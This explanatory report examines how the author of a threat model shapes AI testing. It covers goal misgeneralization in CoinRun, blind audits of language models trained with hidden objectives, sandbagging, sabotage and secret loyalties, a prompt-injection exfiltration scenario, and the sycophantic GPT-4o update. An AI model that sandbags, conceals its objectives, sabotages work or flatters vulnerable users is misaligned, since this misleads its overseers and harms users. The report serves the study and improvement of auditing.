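# How the Party That Defines the Threat Model Shapes Which AI Failures Get Tested

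## What a threat model is and who writes it

A threat model describes what could go wrong with a system, who or what could cause it, by what route, and what harm would result. Security engineers write them for ordinary software, and AI developers, their contractors and government institutes now write them for AI systems, usually before they test anything. This step gets little attention, but it matters because testers mostly look for failures that someone has already written down. They can still find an unlisted failure by accident, but usually nobody looks for it.

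The writer of the list may be the company that builds the AI system, the company that deploys it, an outside auditor, members of the public or a legislature. These parties know different things and have different things to lose, so their lists may well differ. Outsiders' lists may lead testers to failures that the company's own list would have missed, and most of the evidence on whether they do dates from 2025 and 2026.

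### From a list of harms to a test plan

The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a short statement of principles by fifteen security and privacy practitioners, reduces threat modeling to four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the job was good enough. A medical clinic with a website for booking appointments would start answering the first question with a diagram. A textbook chapter from the University of Wisconsin–Madison says the diagram should show the users, the working components, the stored data, the flow of operations, and the trust boundaries (the lines where data from an untrusted person enters a part of the system that acts on it). On the clinic's site, patients log in, the site fetches their records, and the web address of each appointment page ends in a number. One answer to the second question is that a patient could change the number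 and read about a stranger's appointment with an oncologist.

That sentence contains most of a test plan. The harm is disclosure of medical information. The actor is an ordinary patient with a valid login and no special skill, and the route is an edited web address. The clinic still has to choose the test conditions, such as the live site with its real login rules, and a pass mark, such as none of 1,000 altered addresses opening another patient's page. Each choice also leaves something out. For example, a tester who follows this plan won't check whether a receptionist can browse records out of curiosity.

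The same steps apply to AI. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes an office assistant, built on a language model, that can read and send email and look up private company data. The actors are attackers who know something about the assistant. They hide instructions in an email, and the assistant follows them and sends company data out. The route is prompt injection, in which a model treats text in material it reads as an instruction. The result is data exfiltration, in which private data leaves a system for a place its owner did not authorize. Such an assistant is also an agent, the term OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses for a system that works through a task in several steps, using tools and changing things in its surroundings, unlike a plain chatbot that returns one reply.

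The threat model defines which systems, behaviors, conditions and harms testers may or must examine, and what counts as a bad result. CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its vault. A bank worried about burglars gives them lockpicks, while one worried about con artists gives them personnel files, and neither kit is much use for the other job. Likewise, a tool that attacks the office assistant with malicious emails only partly represents the risk that the assistant destroys company infrastructure on its own while working for a well-meaning employee. CSET's survey of 23 red-teaming resources found that their technical design amounts to a built-in threat model, so a team that uses an existing resource lets its developers set part of the team's threat model.

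A threat model that names a harm but doesn't specify the test budget or scoring rules leaves much of the result undetermined, because both can change it substantially. OpenAI reports that in a test of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.4's raw scores suggested it could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The figure fell to about 6 hours once reviewers threw out the runs in which the model had exploited a shortcut.

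Practice is less settled than this sequence suggests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for outside evaluators. It tells them to define what they measure before they start, state what they exclude, and match real conditions of use as far as practical. Some evaluators use "risk models", which are theories of how the thing measured could lead to harm, but UK AISI lists it as an open question whether evaluations should use them at all.

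### Who runs a test and who sets its scope

Here, a system's owner is the organization that develops or deploys it. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) sorts evaluations by the tester's distance from the owner. In first-party evaluation, the owner tests its own system, and in second-party evaluation, it contracts someone else to do so. Third-party evaluators are independent of the owner and have no contract with it, though there are grey areas across all three categories. Industry usage is looser. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, also applies "third-party" to assessors whom a developer engages.

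The party that runs the tests may not be the one that chose which failures to look for. Suppose a clinic hires a security firm to spend a week testing its login page. The firm's staff may be excellent and scrupulous, but the clinic decided what they would test. This is owner-scoped testing, in which the owner sets the list of failures, whoever runs the tests. In independent scoping, an outside party decides which failures to look for. In a blind audit, the investigators don't know whether there is a flaw to find.

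Mixed arrangements are common. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts devised their own attack and found a single pattern that got the model to produce forbidden hacking content. OpenAI supplied the malicious queries they tried it on, so the company determined at least part of what was tested.

The Frontier Model Forum describes three jobs for outsiders. They can confirm the developer's assessment by rerunning its tests or checking its reasoning, which keeps them within the developer's framework. They can use their own methods, which may reveal failures the developer had not considered. Or they can provide expertise the developer lacks, for example in biosecurity. These specialists may well help write the threat model, but only for the developer's internal use.

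Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, within a stated scope. The term used to cover more. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the practice from Prussian war games, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, to the units that the US Department of Defense set up after the September 11 attacks to challenge accepted views. They argue that AI companies have kept only a narrow part of this practice, attacking existing models without questioning the assumptions behind them. A red team in the wider sense could challenge the threat model itself.

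Testers given a broad brief can still search narrowly. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six publicly reported exercises, most of them by AI companies. Some participants who were short of time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder kinds may not have been tested at all.

Threat-model elicitation is the work of drawing up the list of threats, through interviews, adversarial brainstorming or hazard analysis (a structured search for ways a system and its operators could produce an accident). The process ends with the decision whether to release the system. A blocking evaluation is a test the system must pass to be released. The owner records the result of any other test and may release the system even if it fails.

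### Four kinds of miss

Suppose the clinic now adds an AI agent that answers patients' messages and reschedules their appointments. The clinic's testing can miss a failure in four ways.

- *Unlisted.* The vendor trained the agent at clinics where a short waiting list meant that patients had received their care. At the new clinic the agent shortens the list by talking patients out of follow-up visits. This is goal misgeneralization: a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the intended one. The clinic's list covers hackers and wrong dates, so nobody checks.
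- *Listed but untested.* The list includes hidden instructions in attached documents. The testers have five days, spend them all on typed messages, and never open an attachment.
- *Tested under unrepresentative conditions.* The testers do try hidden instructions, but on a copy of the agent that cannot send email. No data leaves, and the agent passes. The live version can send email.
- *Detected but not acted on.* A tester reports that the agent reveals appointments to anyone who supplies a name and a birth date. The clinic files the report as low priority and launches on Monday.

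More testing days would help with the attachments but not with the patients who lost their follow-up visits, because the testers would spend the extra days on hackers and wrong dates.

### The arithmetic of a missing entry

A simple model makes the difference easier to see. For a failure that exists in a system,

P(caught) = s × d × a

where s is the chance that the failure is in scope, d the chance that a test then detects it, and a the chance that someone then acts on the finding. An unlisted failure is a loss at s. A listed but untested failure is a loss at d, and so is one that testers miss because their conditions were unrepresentative. A finding that the owner ignores is a loss at a.

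Suppose the owner's list has a 50% chance of including the failure, and testing and follow-up each work 90% of the time. These numbers are hypothetical.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one list contains the failure | d | a | P(caught) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's list only | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.405 |
| Owner's list, better tests | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.4275 |
| Second list copies the owner's | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.405 |
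| Second list mostly overlaps | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.486 |
| Second list is statistically independent | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.6075 |

Better tests add about two percentage points. Even perfect tests (d = 1) would only bring the total to 0.45, because half of all failures are never tested for. A second list of the same quality adds about twenty points if it is statistically independent of the first, because the chance that at least one list contains the failure rises from 0.5 to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. In the overlapping case, both lists contain the failure with probability 0.4, so that chance rises only to 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, and most of the gain is lost.

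Here, "independent" means that knowing whether the owner listed a failure gives no clue to whether the other party did. A firm with no financial or management ties to the owner can still produce nearly the same list if its staff trained in the same places, read the same papers and use the same public tests. Conversely, a nurse on the clinic's payroll might write a very different list from the software team's. The Threat Modeling Manifesto similarly recommends varied viewpoints because no single representation of a system is ideal, and additional ones may reveal different problems.

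Under this model, adding a second list is not always the best improvement. If the owner's list already covers 95% of failures, an independent second list with the same coverage raises the total only from about 0.77 to 0.81. If the owner acts on only three in ten findings, the total starts at 0.135. A second independent list with s = 0.5 raises it to about 0.20, whereas getting the owner to act on nine in ten would triple the original 0.135. The table also uses the same d and a for the outsider's entries, which might be wrong. An outsider with poor access may test badly, and an owner may find it easier to dismiss a stranger's finding than a colleague's. Of the three, s is the hardest to estimate, because nobody can count the failures that have not been thought of yet.

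### Why owners usually write the list

Owners set the scope mostly for practical reasons. Their staff know how the system works and what changed last week, which outsiders have to ask about. The Frontier Model Forum stresses this internal knowledge and holds that outside assessors should get only the minimum information necessary, to protect things like training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Outside assessment also takes time and computing power. Under these arrangements, the developer decides when to bring assessors in and how deeply they examine the system.

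Legal risk also limits what outsiders test. Company terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and Longpre and Appel warn that a broad reading of such terms can deter people from looking for flaws at all. They want companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. They also point out that many developers that offer bounties pay only for security flaws. These programs are owner-scoped, however many outsiders take part, because the developer decides which flaws count.

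*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) gives two reasons to expect bias. First, a developer has conflicting incentives because it competes on speed and capability while also judging whether its own product is too risky to release. Its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow the scope or sign off early. Second, people in a close-knit team share assumptions, keep doubts to themselves and explain warnings away together. This doesn't require bad faith, and it could continue even if the company removed every commercial pressure.

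The Forum represents the owners, and several of Brundage's coauthors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems and would gain from more auditing. As evidence, Brundage and colleagues cite government institutes in the UK and the US, which tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This shows that outsiders can add something, but it doesn't show whether they had a different list or were better at searching the same one, which is the difference between s and d in the model.

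Outside evaluators have their own reasons to test some things and not others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated grading leads evaluators to favor what a machine can score easily over what they meant to measure. Many evaluators also depend on the model owner's goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

Comparing the lists directly would settle much of this, but few outsiders can do so. Companies and evaluators typically don't publish substantive threat models, according to Brundage and colleagues, and the contracts that set the scope of outside tests are usually confidential. Omissions from an owner's list therefore tend to become public only after something goes wrong, or when a company lets outsiders examine its systems and records.

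## Goal misgeneralization and the blind audit of a model with a hidden objective

Researchers who build a flaw into a system know what a test should find, so they can check whether it does. These experiments can show how a thorough test misses that a system has learned the wrong thing, and what an investigator needs to find a flaw nobody has described. They can't measure how often companies leave real failures off their lists of what to test for.

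### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The player starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. The agent practiced for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, too many for it to succeed by memorizing routes. In every level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

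The researchers then moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to go right. In training, going right had always led to the coin, so an agent that learned to go right earned the same reward as one that learned to get the coin.

Heading for the end wall would have worked just as well in training, so the researchers tested whether the agent had learned to do that. They made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there.

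Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels made the agent pursue it much more reliably, and more randomization helped further. The 100,000 original levels had varied in many ways, but not in where the coin was placed. Even without randomization, the agent missed moved coins somewhat less often than a player who couldn't see them would have, so the coin had some influence on its behavior.

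An agent that died or got stuck would have shown a different problem, capability misgeneralization, in which an agent's skills break down in a new situation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports both problems in one agent. Its task was to visit colored spheres in the right order, and in training it had a partner that knew the order, so it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skillfully followed it from one penalty to the next, although it could observe the penalties. It therefore scored worse than an agent stuck in place, which would usually have scored about zero.

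The designers specified the reward correctly in both cases. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the coin example to distinguish goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what the designers want. CoinRun gave a reward if and only if the agent collected the coin, so a reviewer who checked the reward line by line would have approved it.

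### A test that shares the designer's assumption

Suppose the developer of the CoinRun agent tests it on 100 new levels from the same level generator. The obstacles are hard, but the coin is always at the far right, and the agent gets a perfect score.

Let p be the fraction of possible test levels in which the coin is somewhere else. If the developer draws n levels independently, the chance that none of them has a moved coin is

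(1 − p)^n

The last column below shows the average score of an agent that misses every moved coin and collects all the others.

| p | No moved coin in 100 levels | No moved coin in 1,000 levels | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 99% |
| 0.02 | 0.13 | less than 0.00001 | 98% |

At p = 0, the developer could test forever without learning anything about the coin, as with the unlisted failure in the clinic example. At p = 0.01, more testing helps, and 299 levels give a 95% chance of including at least one moved coin. But the developer also has to notice the failure, and an agent that misses every moved coin still scores about 99% on such a test, which most people would call a pass. If the agent reaches a moved coin by accident half the time, the chance that 100 levels reveal no failure rises from 0.37 to 0.61.

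An outside laboratory that borrows the developer's level generator also has p = 0. But anyone who thinks to ask what happens when the coin is elsewhere can find the failure by editing levels, without the agent's code or training records. Two of the other environments that Langosco and colleagues used, a maze with cheese in it and a game of keys and chests, came from published ideas by other researchers, who had listed these failures before anyone tested for them.

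An independent tester can still miss a failure by choosing the wrong test cases. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example arithmetic problems, each with exactly two unknowns whose values it had to ask the user for. Gopher then did well on problems with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" A tester who suspected that the number of unknowns mattered, but tried only one and three, would have found nothing wrong.

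Both papers predate current AI systems by several generations, so they can't show how often those systems misgeneralize. But the arithmetic applies to models of any size whenever two things always occur together in a test and may occur separately in use.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

CoinRun's agent did not conceal what it had learned. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), posed a harder problem, a language model that would not reveal its objective. The objective was a kind of sycophancy toward a reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training. A model with this objective gives the answers it predicts will score highly, whether or not they help the user. One symptom was that it recommended bottled water too often.

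*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which later borrowed several of the methods, reports that Marks and colleagues trained the model on documents describing the behavior and trained it adversarially against attempts to extract a confession. Four teams with differing access to the model then investigated it without being told what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective.

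*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that directly questioning the model in that experiment had a 0% success rate under realistic access. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) credits sparse autoencoders, among other techniques, with helping to find the hidden objective. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into features that a person can often label, and the teams looked at which features were active.

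None of the four teams knew the model's hidden objective, so blindness can't explain why three succeeded and one didn't. Differences in access might explain it, but so might skill or luck, and four teams are too few to tell. The same people also can't repeat the audit, because they know the answer after the first time.

Software can play it repeatedly. In July 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built an automated investigator and set it the same problem. As Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports, a single investigator found the objective 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fix on its first idea. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic found two kinds of tool to be key: interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and a search of the training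 data by meaning. (It also developed the investigator on the game it used for scoring, so the 42% may be flattering.)

Both kinds of tool need the model's internals and training data, which the owner normally keeps private. An outsider with an entirely new list of concerns but only chat access would probably have missed this objective. Asking the right question was enough in CoinRun but not here. In P(caught) = s × d × a, an independent list can raise s, but d may stay close to zero without access.

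### Later games with human and automated auditors

Auditors who know what to look for may still miss it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) told their auditors the threat in advance. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organization FAR.AI, prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they performed below their true ability on some tests, and three were honest. The auditors had 160 person-hours to work out which were which.

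The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They gave each of the honest models a more than 90% chance of sandbagging, partly because two of them had odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. They also called Cedar, which was a sandbagger, "the only model that should be deployed".

With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the auditors classified two of the five correctly, still fewer than they would average by flipping coins. The most useful method was to train a model on one correct answer and see whether its score jumped. When the researchers tried this fully afterwards, it worked on both sandbaggers, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging. The auditors knew to look for sandbagging from the first hour, so their errors came entirely from the difficulty of detecting it.

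Anthropic's auditing did better against an easier target. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work but not to hide it, and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who did not know which models were which, then read the agent's reports and the most suspicious conversations, and classified all five models correctly within the two hours allowed.

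The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had correctly flagged damning conversations from the other two, but these got lost among thousands of others, many of them mildly odd. A detected failure can therefore go unreported within the software, before it reaches a manager. Anthropic also wrote this threat model, built the saboteurs and supplied the auditor, so the result is evidence that an owner can find a fairly blatant failure that is already in its threat model.

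In the largest of these experiments, which covers more kinds of flaw, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, favoring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations. An automated investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make up to ten guesses per run, so the scoring was lenient. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts.

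Tools that read the models' internals did worse than that. They helped with the easiest models to audit but on average made audits of the hardest ones slightly worse, which complicates the case for access. Training data has helped more consistently, though in only two experiments, Anthropic's search of the data and one by Lamerton and Roger described below.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a ready-made list of scenarios can narrow an audit. In one condition, the investigator could read results from Petri, an automated tool that expands short scenario descriptions into test conversations. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage. With access to its results, the investigator recognized deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it recognized a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Investigators that read Petri's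 summaries questioned the models about a third as often. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which investigators without the summaries almost never raised. Overall success fell from 35.5% to 30.9%.

This is about the most direct demonstration available that the source of the list affects what an audit finds. The result comes from one list and one fairly small auditing model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the effect could be weaker in an auditor that is better at ignoring bad leads.

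Lamerton and Roger varied the auditor's knowledge in steps. They trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts on behalf of one politician, but only in narrow circumstances. They then questioned the models using five fixed techniques.

| What the auditor knew | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The circumstances that trigger this loyalty | 0% |
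| The politician's name, but not the circumstances | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique |

So auditors could consider the right category of failure, and even the right circumstances, and still find nothing because they didn't know the name of whoever the model favored. A threat model that includes "the model may secretly favor someone" lists the failure but gives a tester very little help in finding it. An automated audit with Petri did no better at the first three levels. When the researchers instead had another model scan samples of the training data, it picked out harmful examples even when these were a small share of the total, although its precision dropped as the share shrank.

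Automated auditors also create a new problem, because a capable one may find the planted flaw by inspecting the test equipment. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes the precautions for a blinded test of GPT-6 Astra, which could examine medical prediction models only by sending them queries. The experimenters removed file paths from error messages, made sure flawed and clean models replied in the same format, and reviewed any attempt by the auditor to look inside the query tool.

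### Whether planted flaws are a fair test

Nearly all these success rates come from tests in which researchers planted the flaws. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and there is evidence for both, so the rates could overstate or understate how well auditing works on natural flaws.

Researchers usually plant a flaw by training an existing model further on a narrow set of examples, which leaves detectable traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 such models with that of the models they came from. The traces showed up even on unrelated text, and an automated investigator could use them to identify what the training had been for. The paper calls these traces "artificially strong" compared with what realistic, varied training would leave.

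*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three interpretability tools that had helped auditors find planted flaws on behavior that nobody had planted. For example, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers asked an AI predictor, with and without the tools, whether a given change to a prompt would alter the behavior. None of the tools improved its predictions.

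Karvonen and colleagues suggest an explanation. A planted quirk shows up inside the model as an out-of-place concept that an auditor can look for, while the cause of a natural quirk is usually something ordinary in the prompt, such as a variable name. This is a serious problem for applying the results of auditing games to natural quirks. But predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering that a behavior exists, and a tool could be bad at the first and still useful for the second.

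Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained sandbagging in directly, which may have made it harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by accident. A model that decides to underperform by reasoning about it might reveal this in its written reasoning, but theirs could underperform without reasoning about it. Red teams also choose flaws that will be hard for auditors to find, while most accidental flaws aren't designed to evade detection.

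Audit results also depend heavily on how researchers plant the behaviors. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, average success across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending only on how the researchers trained in the behaviors and trained the models not to confess. *The Model Organism Lottery* also found very large differences between training methods, with few patterns that held across models and tools. *How to train your model organism* (2026), a study of medical models, found that measures of how realistic a planted flaw is correlate with how easy it is to audit, but did not show that one causes the other.

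It therefore seems wrong to read 13%, 42% or 58% as the chance that an audit would catch a real flaw. The figures are more useful for comparing auditors, tools or starting lists on the same models, though even those comparisons may not hold for other models.

Even with more realistic training, these games couldn't measure how often auditors find failures that nobody has imagined, because someone has to think of a flaw before planting it. CoinRun is a partial exception, since nobody trained the agent to run past coins, but the researchers had a good idea of what they would see when they moved one. The sphere-following agent, which was built for research on how agents learn from one another, comes closer to a full exception. Shah and colleagues didn't design its failure but found it by giving the agent a partner that was wrong.

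## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users, and unintentionally made it strikingly sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more alarming cases. In one, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

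OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, is a fairly rare public account of what a developer did and did not test before a release.

### Training and release

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

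Each change had looked beneficial individually, but such changes can still cause harm together, as a made-up example shows. Suppose training rewards a weighted average of a primary signal and user approval. An honest answer scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. When user approval has a weight of 0.1, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.86 to 0.63. Raising the weight to 0.3 looks harmless because the honest answer still scores higher, 0.78 to 0.69. Another increase of the same size, to 0.5, puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.75 to 0.70. This would be goal misspecification rather than goal misgeneralization, since the reward itself favors flattery.

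The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback to a version from late March, a process that took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained publicly that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the March version was one of those updates.

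### Four stages of review

| Stage | What OpenAI examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Expert employees' impressions after extended use | Some testers felt the behavior was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by a malicious user, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
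| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI describes only its safety evaluations as able to block a launch, and the threat model behind those evaluations didn't fit this failure because sycophancy needs no malicious user. It usually harms the user, who may have wanted honest advice. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but it used these more to track progress than to block a launch. It reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new product features, and it expected this update to be fairly subtle, so red teamers may never have seen it. According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from its framework for assessing risks before deployment ten days before the release, although flattering individual users is a rather different problem.

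None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. The company was researching mirroring, in which a model echoes its user, and emotional reliance, an unhealthy dependence on or attachment to a chatbot, but neither line of research had become part of the release process.

The A/B tests, which compared users of the new version with users of the old one, were a poor check because they measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will probably earn them in a test too. The CoinRun levels with the coin always at the far right had a similar fault. For GPT-4o, training and testing both assumed that people approve of what is good for them.

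Average ratings can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI hasn't said how many users were in its A/B test, but if it had 10,000, about seven would have been in that group, and some of them might well have rated the flattering version highly.

Usage figures were not much better. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were more likely to return daily to the new version, which counted in its favor. But OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had followed 981 people for a month in the fall of 2024, and those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness may cause heavy use instead of resulting from it, but in either case daily return is weak evidence that a chatbot is good for someone.

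### A known risk that nobody tested

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic, and employees had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But the company's release tests did not include one for sycophancy.

Outside commentators disagree about which step failed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thinks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that OpenAI didn't know the model was disobeying its goals because it hadn't run the right tests. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a commentary on OpenAI's post, thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Adler therefore describes a failure that was listed but not tested for, and Willison describes one that was detected but not acted on.

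The classification depends partly on how much the testers had noticed, and the accounts conflict. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. If so, OpenAI's own experts had identified the failure fairly precisely before the release. In both accounts, managers had a warning but gave more weight to favorable user data. The failure is probably best classified as a known risk that OpenAI didn't formally test for, with informal evidence that it set aside.

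A sycophancy test alone might not have stopped the release. OpenAI could have used it only to track progress, as it did with its tests for hallucination and deception. Used that way, the test would have raised d, the chance of detection, in the formula P(caught) = s × d × a, but left a, the chance of action, low. The test would also have needed a strict enough pass mark. Since the March version was already sycophantic, requiring only that the new model be no worse would have allowed a good deal of flattery.

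### What outsiders could have added

An outside tester could have used existing methods to check for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to two public datasets that OpenAI could have used. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes one method, which is to state a user's opinion on philosophy, politics or language research and count how often the model agrees. Another method is to challenge a correct answer. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites findings that follow-ups as simple as "Are you sure?" can make models change their response 46% of the time and reduce overall performance by 17%.

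There was also published evidence that the new reward signal was risky. Anthropic had built a dataset of 266 common misconceptions for a 2023 study of preference models, which predict the answers people will like. Georgetown Law reports that these models often scored a well-written answer that affirmed the user's misconception above a more accurate one. An outsider who had read that study could have asked what would happen when OpenAI gave more weight to thumbs-ups.

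Still, the older tests might have missed much of what went wrong in April. They mostly check whether a model gives in to a stated opinion or a challenge, but in many of the worst conversations, people described their own lives and the model praised them. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) argues that methods based on explicit pressure may overlook sycophancy in such exchanges. Newer tests look for it directly. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), for example, scores whether a model validates the user's feelings and perspective, avoids giving clear guidance, or uncritically accepts the user's framing.

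Ordinary users found the problem over a weekend. Fortune described a screenshot in which GPT-4o enthusiastically encouraged someone who felt like both "god" and a "prophet". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. These users could compare screenshots, while someone in an A/B test sees only their own conversation and may take the praise at face value. Public complaints also put pressure on OpenAI to act, which a contractor's report might not have done. But users can find a failure this way only after it has reached them.

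Complaints are also a poor guide to the more serious harm. In March 2025, before the update, Altman and other leaders received a stream of emails from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT, not complaining about it. OpenAI's investigations team was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. The Times eventually found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases span much more than the few days the April update was live, so they can't be used to measure its effects.

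Later independent work has concentrated on long or emotional conversations:

- *SPINE* (2026) runs conversations of up to 25 turns and writes each challenge in response to the model's last reply. Earlier tests mostly used short exchanges or fixed scripts.
- Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, use a simulated user for 10 turns in each of 500 scenarios. They score truthfulness separately from support, so that a model doesn't lose points for basic empathy. Leading models either drifted slowly into sycophancy or became robotic and detached.
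- Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy, in a paper that *Nature* published in April 2026, according to the reference in *Pander Score* (2026).

Outsiders also tested OpenAI's later models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic tested OpenAI models for sycophancy in an exchange between the two companies, and in October, Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. The Stanford team found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems but unable to pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made "meaningful improvements" in long conversations. An MIT laboratory found that GPT-5 still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. These findings are more specific than "the model is too agreeable", and a release test could check for the failures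 they describe.

### OpenAI's changes and its tests in 2026

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try certain updates before release.

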